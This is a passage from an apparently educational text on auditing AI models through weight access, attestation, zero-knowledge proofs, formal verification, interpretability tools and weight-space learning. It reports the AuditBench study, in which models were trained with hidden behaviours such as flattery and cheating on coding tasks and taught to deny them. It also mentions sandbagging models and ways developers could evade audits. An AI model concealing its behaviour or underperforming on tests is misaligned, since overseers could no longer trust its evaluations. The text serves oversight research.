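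One of these is a restricted interface, where the auditor submits an analysis and the developer runs it on the real model, on its own computers, and returns only the results. The developer can also give the auditor a mock model for writing and debugging the analysis.

The results an interface returns can reveal the weights. In the distance network, the first hidden unit multiplies x2 by −1. If the auditor enters x2 = 0.4 and the interface returns that product, −0.4, dividing by 0.4 gives the weight. Repeating this for every connection would copy the network. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone settle the dispute. They acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure at once.

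On-site inspection avoids much of this problem. The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices, with full access to the weights but no way to take them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Travel makes on-site inspection expensive, and a small auditing firm couldn't do it every week.

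Contracts and professional rules can add to either approach, as they do for financial auditors, who face penalties for misusing what they learn. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. They are less sure that, without new laws, a company could enforce its security rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on its staff.

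Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The developer could load the weights and the auditor the tests. Neither would see the other's material, and only the agreed results would leave the enclave.

### What evaluators have received

Outside evaluators of closed models have received something between black-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues found that in voluntary audits up to early 2024, auditors queried the model and read limited documentation.

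Access has widened since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, which users don't normally see in full. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation versions of its systems with different levels of protection, along with the scores its safety filters assigned to conversations. This grey-box access helped both organizations study the filters separately from the model.

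None of this gives auditors a copy of the weights. Open models are the main exception, because anyone can download their weights. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, and Meta and several Chinese companies had published theirs earlier. Researchers can examine these weights in as much detail as they like. For the leading closed models, auditors depend on the access each developer agrees to give.

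### Confirming that the audited weights are the deployed ones

Even if the auditor obtains a file of weights, the company might have supplied an older version by mistake or deliberately chosen one with fewer problems.

The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes a few minutes. If an auditor prints the hash in the report, anyone who later has the file can check whether it is the one the auditor examined. The certificate that a notified body issues under Annex VII must include the data needed to identify the system, and a hash would serve this purpose well.

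However, a hash identifies a file, not a behaviour. If someone swaps the two hidden units of the distance network, the hash changes but the outputs stay the same. The hash also changes when a company stores the weights at lower precision. This change is a useful warning, since lower precision can alter an audit's findings.

The bigger gap is that a matching hash doesn't show which file the company's servers are running. Hardware attestation can help. A chip with this feature contains a secret key that the manufacturer installed. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software the server has loaded and signs the result with the key. That software can then hash the weights as it loads them and add this second hash to the signed statement. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the hash of the weights against the one in the audit report.

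The protected mode on Nvidia's chips slows language models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, compared models running with and without it. The slowdown was less than 7% for most typical queries, and the largest model tested, with 70 billion weights, lost almost no speed.

Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted signing keys from servers with Intel processors and showed that an attacker could also get around Nvidia's protections. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the company under audit often has. Attestation is therefore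 good evidence against a mistake, but weaker evidence against a company determined to cheat.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on trusted hardware. It lets one party prove a mathematical statement without revealing the information behind it. For the distance network, it would work like this:

1. The operator publishes a commitment, which resembles a hash but has a random number mixed in. (With an ordinary hash, an outsider could guess nine simple weights by trying likely lists.)
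2. A customer sends 0.9 and 0.4, and receives the answer 0.5.
3. The operator also sends a proof that it knows nine weights which match the commitment and which turn 0.9 and 0.4 into 0.5.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof and learns nothing else about the weights.

An auditor who has examined the weights can confirm that the commitment matches them. After that, every valid proof links an answer to the audited model, whichever machine produced it. These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the operator must first round the weights, and the proof covers the rounded version.

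Proofs for large models are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove a full run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is too slow for a chatbot to prove each answer before sending it, but an auditor needs proofs of only a sample. Suppose an operator secretly uses a different model for 5% of its answers. If the auditor picks 60 past answers at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 15 hours of computing. For this check to work, the operator must record all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

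| Method | What it proves | Cost | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | A few minutes per file | No practical limit |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded these weights, if its key is still secret | Usually less than 7% of speed | 70 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Up to 15 minutes per run | 13 billion weights |

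Less demanding statistical checks, such as the one in *DiFR*, compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. They don't need special hardware, but they give a probability rather than a proof.

All these methods concern the weights alone. A company can run exactly the audited weights and still change the instructions or filters around them.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

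Sometimes the hashes don't match because the company has trained the audited model a little further. In other cases, a developer claims to have built a model from scratch, and a competitor suspects the developer of copying an existing one. A hash can't distinguish a slightly altered copy from an unrelated model, but comparing the weights often can.

The comparison uses parameter symmetry. Training starts from random weights, so the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect unit 7 of one network to resemble unit 7 of another that started separately. If someone copies a network and trains it further, though, the units usually stay in their places and change only gradually, so the shared order reveals the common origin.

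Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They measure how closely the units of two models match, position by position. They then shuffle the units of one model at random, measure again, and repeat this many times. For two unrelated models, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. If T is the number of shuffles and k is the number that match at least as well as the original order, then

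p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 99 shuffles matches as well as the original, p is 1/100, which means that two independently trained models would match this well by luck at most 1% of the time. The distance network is too small for this test because its two hidden units have only two possible orders. The models in the study had thousands of hidden units per layer.

The team tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models with the same architecture. Some models were derived from others, and the test identified every related pair, even where a developer had trained the copy on a lot of new text. The auditor sets the false alarm rate by choosing a limit for p. At a limit of 0.01, at most about one unrelated pair in a hundred will look related. An auditor who compares one model with a thousand others at that limit should expect up to ten false alarms, and would need a much stricter limit to avoid them.

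A dishonest developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units of the copy, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The team designed a second test for such cases, which relies on the fact that in many language models two separate sets of weights feed each hidden unit. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each set. The two matchings agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, and are independent if the models are unrelated. This test has no exact guarantee about false alarms, although in the experiments it behaved as if it did. It also works on parts of a model, and it identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had been used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

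Knowing a test's false-alarm rate matters when its result is used to accuse someone of copying a model. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compared models by a simpler fingerprint, the way the spread of certain weights varies from layer to layer. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. How strongly the correlation supports that conclusion depends on how often unrelated models score as high, which a comparison with a handful of other models can't establish.

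An auditor can use a test of origin to support or refute a claim about how a developer made a model, which is rarely clear from the finished weights alone. The test doesn't show what the extra training changed, which is a harder problem covered in a later section. It also detects only copied weights. If a developer copies much of a model's behaviour by training a new network from random weights on that model's answers, an auditor using the test would correctly conclude that the two sets of weights are independent.

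## Testing the network and proving properties of it

An auditor who has the right model can run it on test cases, try to prove properties of it, or examine the values it computes along the way. A tool that analyzes weights is worth adopting only if it finds faults that these methods miss, or finds them using fewer resources.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the cases it meets. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor sees no failures, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible. The largest p that remains solves

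(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 100 clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3%. Showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million.

This rule works for models of any size or design. Testing 3,000 random pairs would also have had a 98% chance of finding at least one failure in the flawed distance network. Still, a limit of 0.1% may be too weak. A hospital that sends 10,000 requests a year through a model could see ten failures, and the auditor's statement would still be true.

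The tests have to be independent draws from the cases the model will be used on. Five hundred rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than five hundred different questions. After the developer repairs a model, the auditor needs new tests.

### Shared shortcuts and rare failures

The 3/n limit applies only to the population the tests came from. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) mentions chest X-ray classifiers that had learned to recognise a metal marker on the patient instead of the disease. Such a classifier scores well on test images from the same source as the training images, because they carry the same markers.

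Nusrat and Nusrat's own study used small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. The network either passes a request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist, and four written rules determine which requests it should escalate. One example request specifies 66.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose) across the tumour region and no more than 53.1 gray to the jawbone, although 7.8 cubic centimetres of jawbone must receive the full dose. No plan can meet both requirements, so the network should escalate the request. For some networks, Nusrat and Nusrat arranged the training data so that every request that broke this jawbone rule also broke the rule that caps the dose at the hottest spot. A network could then get every training case right without applying the jawbone rule.

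Tests from the same source can't expose this, however many the auditor runs. An auditor could run 3,000 of them, see no failures and correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% for requests from that source. If 2% of the requests at another hospital break only the jawbone rule, the network will get all of them wrong, and its failure rate there will be twenty times the reported limit.

Random tests can miss rare failures even when the inputs are drawn from the right population. Finding a hidden trigger that occurs in one input in a billion would take about three billion random tests, but anyone who knows the trigger can use it whenever they like.

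### Searching for failures

An auditor can search for inputs that fail instead of drawing them at random. A black-box auditor keeps the inputs that come closest to failing and varies them, while an auditor with the weights can follow gradients toward failure.

Gradients can also lead away from a fault. The flawed distance network has the output y = h1 + h2 + 100·h3, where h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.95), and the auditor is looking for an input pair that makes y greater than 1. At the pair 0.9 and 0.4, h3 is zero and stays zero under small changes, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Following the gradient raises x1 and lowers x2 until the search stops at 1 and 0, where y is 1. This is outside the faulty corner, where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.95. A search that started inside the corner would reach the worst pair, 1 and 1, where y = 5, but only one random start in 800 falls there.

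An auditor with white-box access can get around this by changing internal values directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. Raising h3 from 0 to 0.01 adds 1 to y, so h3 is worth examining. The auditor then needs to find an input that produces this value, such as the pair 1 and 0.96.

Results from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check neural networks, suggest how much gradients help in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for SobolBox, which only queries the network, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that follows gradients. On a set of networks with five inputs, where the best tools found 47 failures, SobolBox found 42 and SuperSimple found 38. On a network with 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of 662 failures, while SuperSimple found all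 662. The tools differ in other ways too, but the pattern makes sense because more inputs mean more directions to try, and one gradient covers them all.

The 3/n limit doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because the inputs tested aren't a random sample of real use. For the same reason, finding a failure this way doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

### Comparing the network with written rules

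To test a model, an auditor needs to know the right answers. For the lending model in an earlier section, those answers came from records of past applicants. If the requirement can be written as a program, the auditor can use the program to compute the right answer for any input, including combinations of values that appear in no records.

This removes the shared shortcut. Nusrat and Nusrat coded their four rules and compared the code's answers with each network's on about 400,000 requests, most of them drawn evenly across the full range of doses and volumes. Such requests can break the jawbone rule without breaking any of the others. The comparison exposed the flaws in all 18 flawed networks, two more than a language model found by reading the weights.

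The comparison can also find failures that may not matter. Three networks trained without a planted flaw still disagreed with the rules thousands of times each, probably because their training requests did not cover parts of the input range. A hospital needs to know whether the requests that produced these disagreements can ever occur. If the written rules are incomplete, the comparison can miss real failures, because a network that follows the rules perfectly will pass.

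Even if 400,000 comparisons found no failures, the auditor could conclude only that the failure rate is below about one in 130,000 for evenly drawn requests. The auditor needs a proof to rule out failures altogether.

### Proving a property of the distance network

Formal verification covers every input in a range with one calculation. The auditor specifies the range and a condition on the output. The verifier then proves that the condition holds, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

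The original distance network computes h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
2. The max(0, …) step removes the negative part, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

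These interval bounds give only y ≤ 2, which neither proves nor refutes the requirement. They are loose because the last step adds the largest possible h1 to the largest possible h2, although no input produces both. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

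Every pair belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

The same method finds the error in the flawed version. It needs one more split, on whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1.95. If it doesn't, h3 is off and y ≤ 1. If it does, h3 is on, and the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1 gives y = 5, which is a counterexample.

Each hidden unit can be on or off, so n units create up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty units can create about a million cases, and 300 can create about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proving properties of these networks is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that stays fast on every network.

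Verifiers therefore split as rarely as they can. A unit that stays on, or stays off, across the whole input range needs no split. For the others, many tools use linear bounds, which keep x1 and x2 in the formula instead of replacing them with ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. This gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, x1 and x2 cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without a split. In deeper networks the bounds usually loosen from layer to layer, so the verifier splits on one unit, calculates new bounds for both cases, and repeats this until it has settled every case or run out of time. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound.

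### What current verifiers can handle

The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

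| Networks | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

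Size isn't the only obstacle. α,β-CROWN left 77 vision transformer problems unsolved, even though those networks have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGGNet16. Part of the reason is that the time limit averaged about 100 seconds per transformer problem, compared with 20 minutes per VGGNet16 problem. Transformers, including large language models, also multiply and divide activations, and straight lines fit those operations less closely than they fit max(0, …).

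Most image problems cover only small changes to one picture, for instance whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The 18 proofs for VGGNet16 therefore provide very little information about its behaviour on other photographs. A requirement about every possible input is more realistic for a network with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five, or the radiotherapy networks, which have eight inputs and between 433 and 4,801 weights.

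In 2026 the competition also adopted a new format for properties that compare several runs of a network. An auditor of a lending model could use it to state that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Fifty problems in a second track tested this kind of property, called monotonicity, on the aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all fifty.

Building a verifier has become easier too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck came second and settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

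Other verifiers did make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may have a far better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The scoring doesn't resolve this, because a proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is a reason for caution. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

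Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds the result of each step. Ladner and colleagues warn that inputs very close to a limit can pass or fail depending on how the software does the arithmetic. An auditor can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one required.

### Why most requirements on language models resist proof

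To verify a language model, an auditor must prove that its answer M(w) meets a condition R for every text w in some set D. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this is feasible only if D has a compact description, such as a logical formula. There are far too many texts up to a given length to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and in the worst case an auditor with only black-box access would have to try a large share of them.

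Writing R is often harder still. The condition y ≤ 1.5 is already a formula, but nobody has a formula for "never gives dangerous medical advice", which depends on what a text means. The auditor could train a second network to recognise dangerous advice and verify that the score it gives the first network's answers stays low. The proof would then cover only the score, so the first network could still give dangerous advice that the second fails to recognise. Some narrow conditions are easy to write, for example that an answer never contains a particular phone number, but few legal duties are like this.

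Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states, for which verification algorithms already exist. Their construction starts from a single-layer transformer and requires the model's output for every pair of text fragments up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of two, there are 2.5 billion fragments, and the table of outputs has a row and a column for each. The method therefore runs into the same exponential growth, at least for realistic vocabulary sizes.

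Other researchers prove smaller statements about parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Attention is the mechanism that passes information between tokens. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) also verifies one layer at a time, because current verifiers don't scale to the whole model. Results like these can support an auditor's interpretation of one layer, but they don't prove that the model's answers meet a requirement.

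### Reading the model's activations

Since proofs are out of reach, auditors of language models also examine activations, which can contain information that the answer doesn't reveal.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations, like the one for users' politics in the previous section. The distance network returns 0.5 for both (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), so its output doesn't show which number was larger. However, h1 is positive only when x1 is larger, and h2 only when x2 is, so a probe that checks the sign of h1 − h2 always identifies the larger number. But the network's output doesn't depend on this information. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, an auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect a particular problem.

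A sparse autoencoder is useful when the auditor has no particular suspicion. It is a separate network that describes the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. If *a* stands for the activations at one point in the model, then

features = φ(W₁·a + b₁)

a ≈ W₂·features + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights and biases. The function φ keeps most features at zero for any given text, usually with the help of a penalty during training. A program then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, and the auditor reads the labels.

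The second equation is only approximate, so the features may not match what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. On average across GPT-2's layers, the measured overlap was equivalent to about 11 of the 20. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, it was 17 or 18. When they rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 5 in GPT-2 and 14 in Gemma. In one of their examples, a paraphrase replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features' labels would have approved a request that they should have blocked.

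Part of the problem comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also retrained an autoencoder to stay close to GPT-2 under such changes. This cut the largest error they couldn't rule out by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. It is easier to use than a list of features, but it can sound just as fluent when it is wrong, so an auditor has to confirm its answers by testing.

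All of these tools depend on the inputs the auditor chooses. If none of those inputs triggers a hidden behaviour, the activations may contain no trace of it.

### An exercise with 56 altered models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tools help an investigator. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and expressing scepticism about AI laws. They made four copies for each behaviour, giving 56 models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Both copies in each pair were trained not to confess, one more strongly than the other.

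An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without knowing what the team had planted. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one other tool. It then gave ten predictions and succeeded if any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Some of the black-box tools gave the agent more control over the text than an ordinary chat window does. The agent could write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text without any chat format. In another set of runs, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques.

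| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Control over the text, with the agent writing the prompts | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Control over the text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | Black-box | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Five white-box tools, average | White-box | About 35% |

The white-box figure follows from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for the four types of copy, but the effect of the tools varied widely between types. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The least useful tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't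 have and the agent followed these false leads.

The best black-box tool also worked mainly on models that had learned from documents, and with those it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent's skill limited the results. For one copy that was sceptical about AI laws, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, compared with 15 for the best black-box tools. But when the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tasks, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming and the agent failed to work out why they mattered, though a more capable agent might have.

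These results don't settle whether auditors need white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

For an auditor, the larger gap is that every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent's 58% success rate doesn't measure how often it would report a problem in a sound model. Such false positives are likely, because the agent gets ten guesses per run. None of the five white-box tools treated the weights as data; they all worked on activations.

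### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | A limit on the failure rate, about 3/n after n clean tests | Independent cases from real use, with known answers | The cases share a shortcut with the training data, or failures are too rare |
| Search for failures | That a failure exists | Queries, and preferably gradients | Finding nothing gives no limit on the failure rate |
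| Comparison with written rules | How often the network breaks the rules on inputs the auditor chooses | The requirement as a program | The rules are incomplete, or failures are too rare |
| Formal verification | That a property holds for every input in a range, or a counterexample | The weights, the architecture and a precise property | The verifier runs out of time or contains an error, or real inputs fall outside the range |
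| Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles | Clues about what information the model holds | Activations and a trained reading tool | The tool misreads the model, or the model doesn't use the information |
| Investigation by an AI agent | A suspected behaviour that further tests can confirm | Chat access, and preferably control over the text format | The model conceals the behaviour well, or the agent accuses a sound model |

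## Training networks to read the weights of other networks

The methods in the previous section examine one network at a time. In weight-space learning, a model called a reader learns from the weights of thousands of networks to predict a property of a new one, though its prediction, unlike a proof, can be wrong. The reader may be a neural network or a simpler statistical model.

### Building a population and training a reader

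The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many networks, usually with different settings. This collection is the model population.
2. Label each network with the property of interest, such as its accuracy on test images.
3. Train a reader that takes a network's weights as input and predicts the label.
4. Test the reader on networks left out of its training.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues did this with small image classifiers. They trained about 30,000 networks on each of four image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers. Every network had the same architecture and 4,970 weights, but the team randomly varied training settings such as the learning rate and the share of the images used. They measured each network's accuracy and trained readers to predict it from the weights, using 15,000 networks from each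 collection for training and the rest for testing.

Splitting the networks into training and test halves is easy to get wrong. Two networks trained with the same settings from different random starts often perform almost identically. If one is in each half, a weight-reading network can score well just by recognising the settings. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore trained only one network for each combination of settings. They pointed out that an earlier study had trained three per combination without keeping them in the same half. In that study, the variance of the gap between training and test accuracy was about a hundred times smaller among three networks with the same settings than across the whole collection.

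Researchers mostly report two scores. The first, R², compares the reader's errors with those of someone who always guesses the population's average:

R² = 1 − Σ(aₖ − âₖ)² / Σ(aₖ − ā)²

Here aₖ is the true accuracy of network k, âₖ is the prediction and ā is the average. A perfect reader scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best reader in the 2020 study scored between 0.984 and 0.993 on the four collections.

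The second score, Kendall's τ (tau), measures only how well the reader ranks the networks. It is the number of pairs of networks in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means the reader orders 95% of pairs correctly. Random ranking would give a τ of 0 on average.

Both scores depend on the population of networks tested. Many of the 2020 networks had learned almost nothing and were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten equally common classes. A reader can get much of its R² by separating these failures from the networks that work. An auditor is more likely to need to compare two working models, which is harder.

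### One function, many lists of weights

Two changes described in the first section leave the distance network's output y the same. The table shows what each does to the weights and the hidden units when the inputs are 0.9 and 0.4.

| Version | Weights into h1 | Weights into h2 | Weights into y | h1, h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden units swapped | −1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
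| h1's incoming weights doubled, outgoing weight halved | 2, −2, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

Swapping works for every input because addition gives the same total in either order. Doubling and halving works because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z), so the unit's output doubles and the halved outgoing weight cancels the change. A non-zero bias must double too. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many lists give this same function. Other components have symmetries too. For example, Han and colleagues note that a softmax, the step that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount.

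A network with two hidden layers of 16 units each has 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ orderings of each layer, so reordering alone gives (16!)² ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ versions of the network that compute the same function. No model population could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

The arbitrary order of a network's units is a problem for a reader that takes the weights as one long list. It has to learn that 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0 and −1, 1, 0, 1, −1, 0 represent the same network, and then learn something similar for every other network. One remedy is to add copies of each network with the units shuffled to the training data. Another is to rearrange all the networks so that similar units occupy the same positions. A third is to design the reader so that the order of the units can't affect its answer.

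*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) compares all three approaches on small networks that had each learned a wave of the form a·sin(bx). The readers had to recover a and b from the weights. A plain reader had a mean squared error of 7.39. Training on shuffled copies reduced the error to 5.65, and rearranging the weights reduced it to 4.47. Two readers with the symmetry built in had errors of 1.39 and 1.13.

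If ρ is a change to the weights θ that leaves the network's behaviour the same, a reader r should give the same output before and after the change, r(ρ(θ)) = r(θ), which is called invariance. A tool F that outputs new weights needs a related property called equivariance, F(ρ(θ)) = ρ(F(θ)), so that reordering the units of the original network reorders the units of the edited network in the same way.

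### Summary statistics

The simplest way to ignore the order is to describe each layer by a few statistics. For each of the four layers, Unterthiner and colleagues calculated the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the biases and, separately, of the other weights, which gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. Their best reader was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

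The reader did better with these 56 statistics than with all 4,970 weights on every collection. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, R² was 0.984 with the statistics and 0.970 with the weights. The statistics can all be calculated from the weights, but a reader with fewer inputs can learn from fewer examples.

However, the statistics don't record which weight belongs to which connection. Suppose someone rearranges the distance network's weights so that those into h1 are 1, 1, 0 and those into h2 are −1, −1, 0. Each layer still contains the same numbers, so the statistics don't change. But h1 is now x1 + x2, h2 is always zero, and the network computes the sum of its inputs instead of the distance between them. For 0.9 and 0.4, it returns 1.3 instead of 0.5. A reader that receives only the statistics can't distinguish the two networks.

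### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the weights θ into a much shorter code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the weights from the code. Training reduces the squared distance between the original weights θ and the rebuilt weights θ̂:

‖θ − θ̂‖² = Σ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

Researchers can first train an autoencoder to turn each network's weights into a code. This training needs no labels, so it can use large numbers of undocumented networks. Researchers then train a small predictor on the codes of the few networks whose properties they know. SANE, one such autoencoder, cuts a network's weight matrices into pieces and processes them in sequence, much as a language model processes words.

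However, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and a large change in the weights can cause none. In the flawed distance network, the faulty third unit, h3, has a bias of −1.95. If the decoder rebuilds this bias as −2, the squared distance is only 0.0025, but h3 then stays at zero for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the rebuilt network no longer has the flaw. An auditor who examined the rebuilt network would conclude that the original was sound. Swapping the two units of the sound network produces a squared distance of 16 but doesn't change its behaviour.

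Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Is Not Enough*, found that autoencoders with low reconstruction error rebuilt networks that performed worse than the originals. They added a second term to the training objective that penalises differences between the original and rebuilt networks' outputs on the same inputs. This improved results on every task they tried. The added term would help with the flawed distance network only if those inputs included some from the faulty corner.

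Many autoencoders also ignore parameter symmetry. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) compared how well SANE and other readers rank image classifiers by accuracy. SANE came last, with a τ of 0.633. They attribute this mainly to their training set, which was about five times smaller than the one SANE's developers used, so the comparison may understate what SANE can do.

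### Graph metanetworks

A metanetwork can keep the connections and still ignore the order. Ganju and colleagues built an early version in 2018 that treats each layer as a set of units. As *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes it, the reader has a small network φ for each layer and another network, ρ, that combines the results. Applied to the distance network's hidden layer, φ would summarise each unit's incoming weights and bias, and the reader would add the summaries:

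φ(1, −1, 0) + φ(−1, 1, 0)

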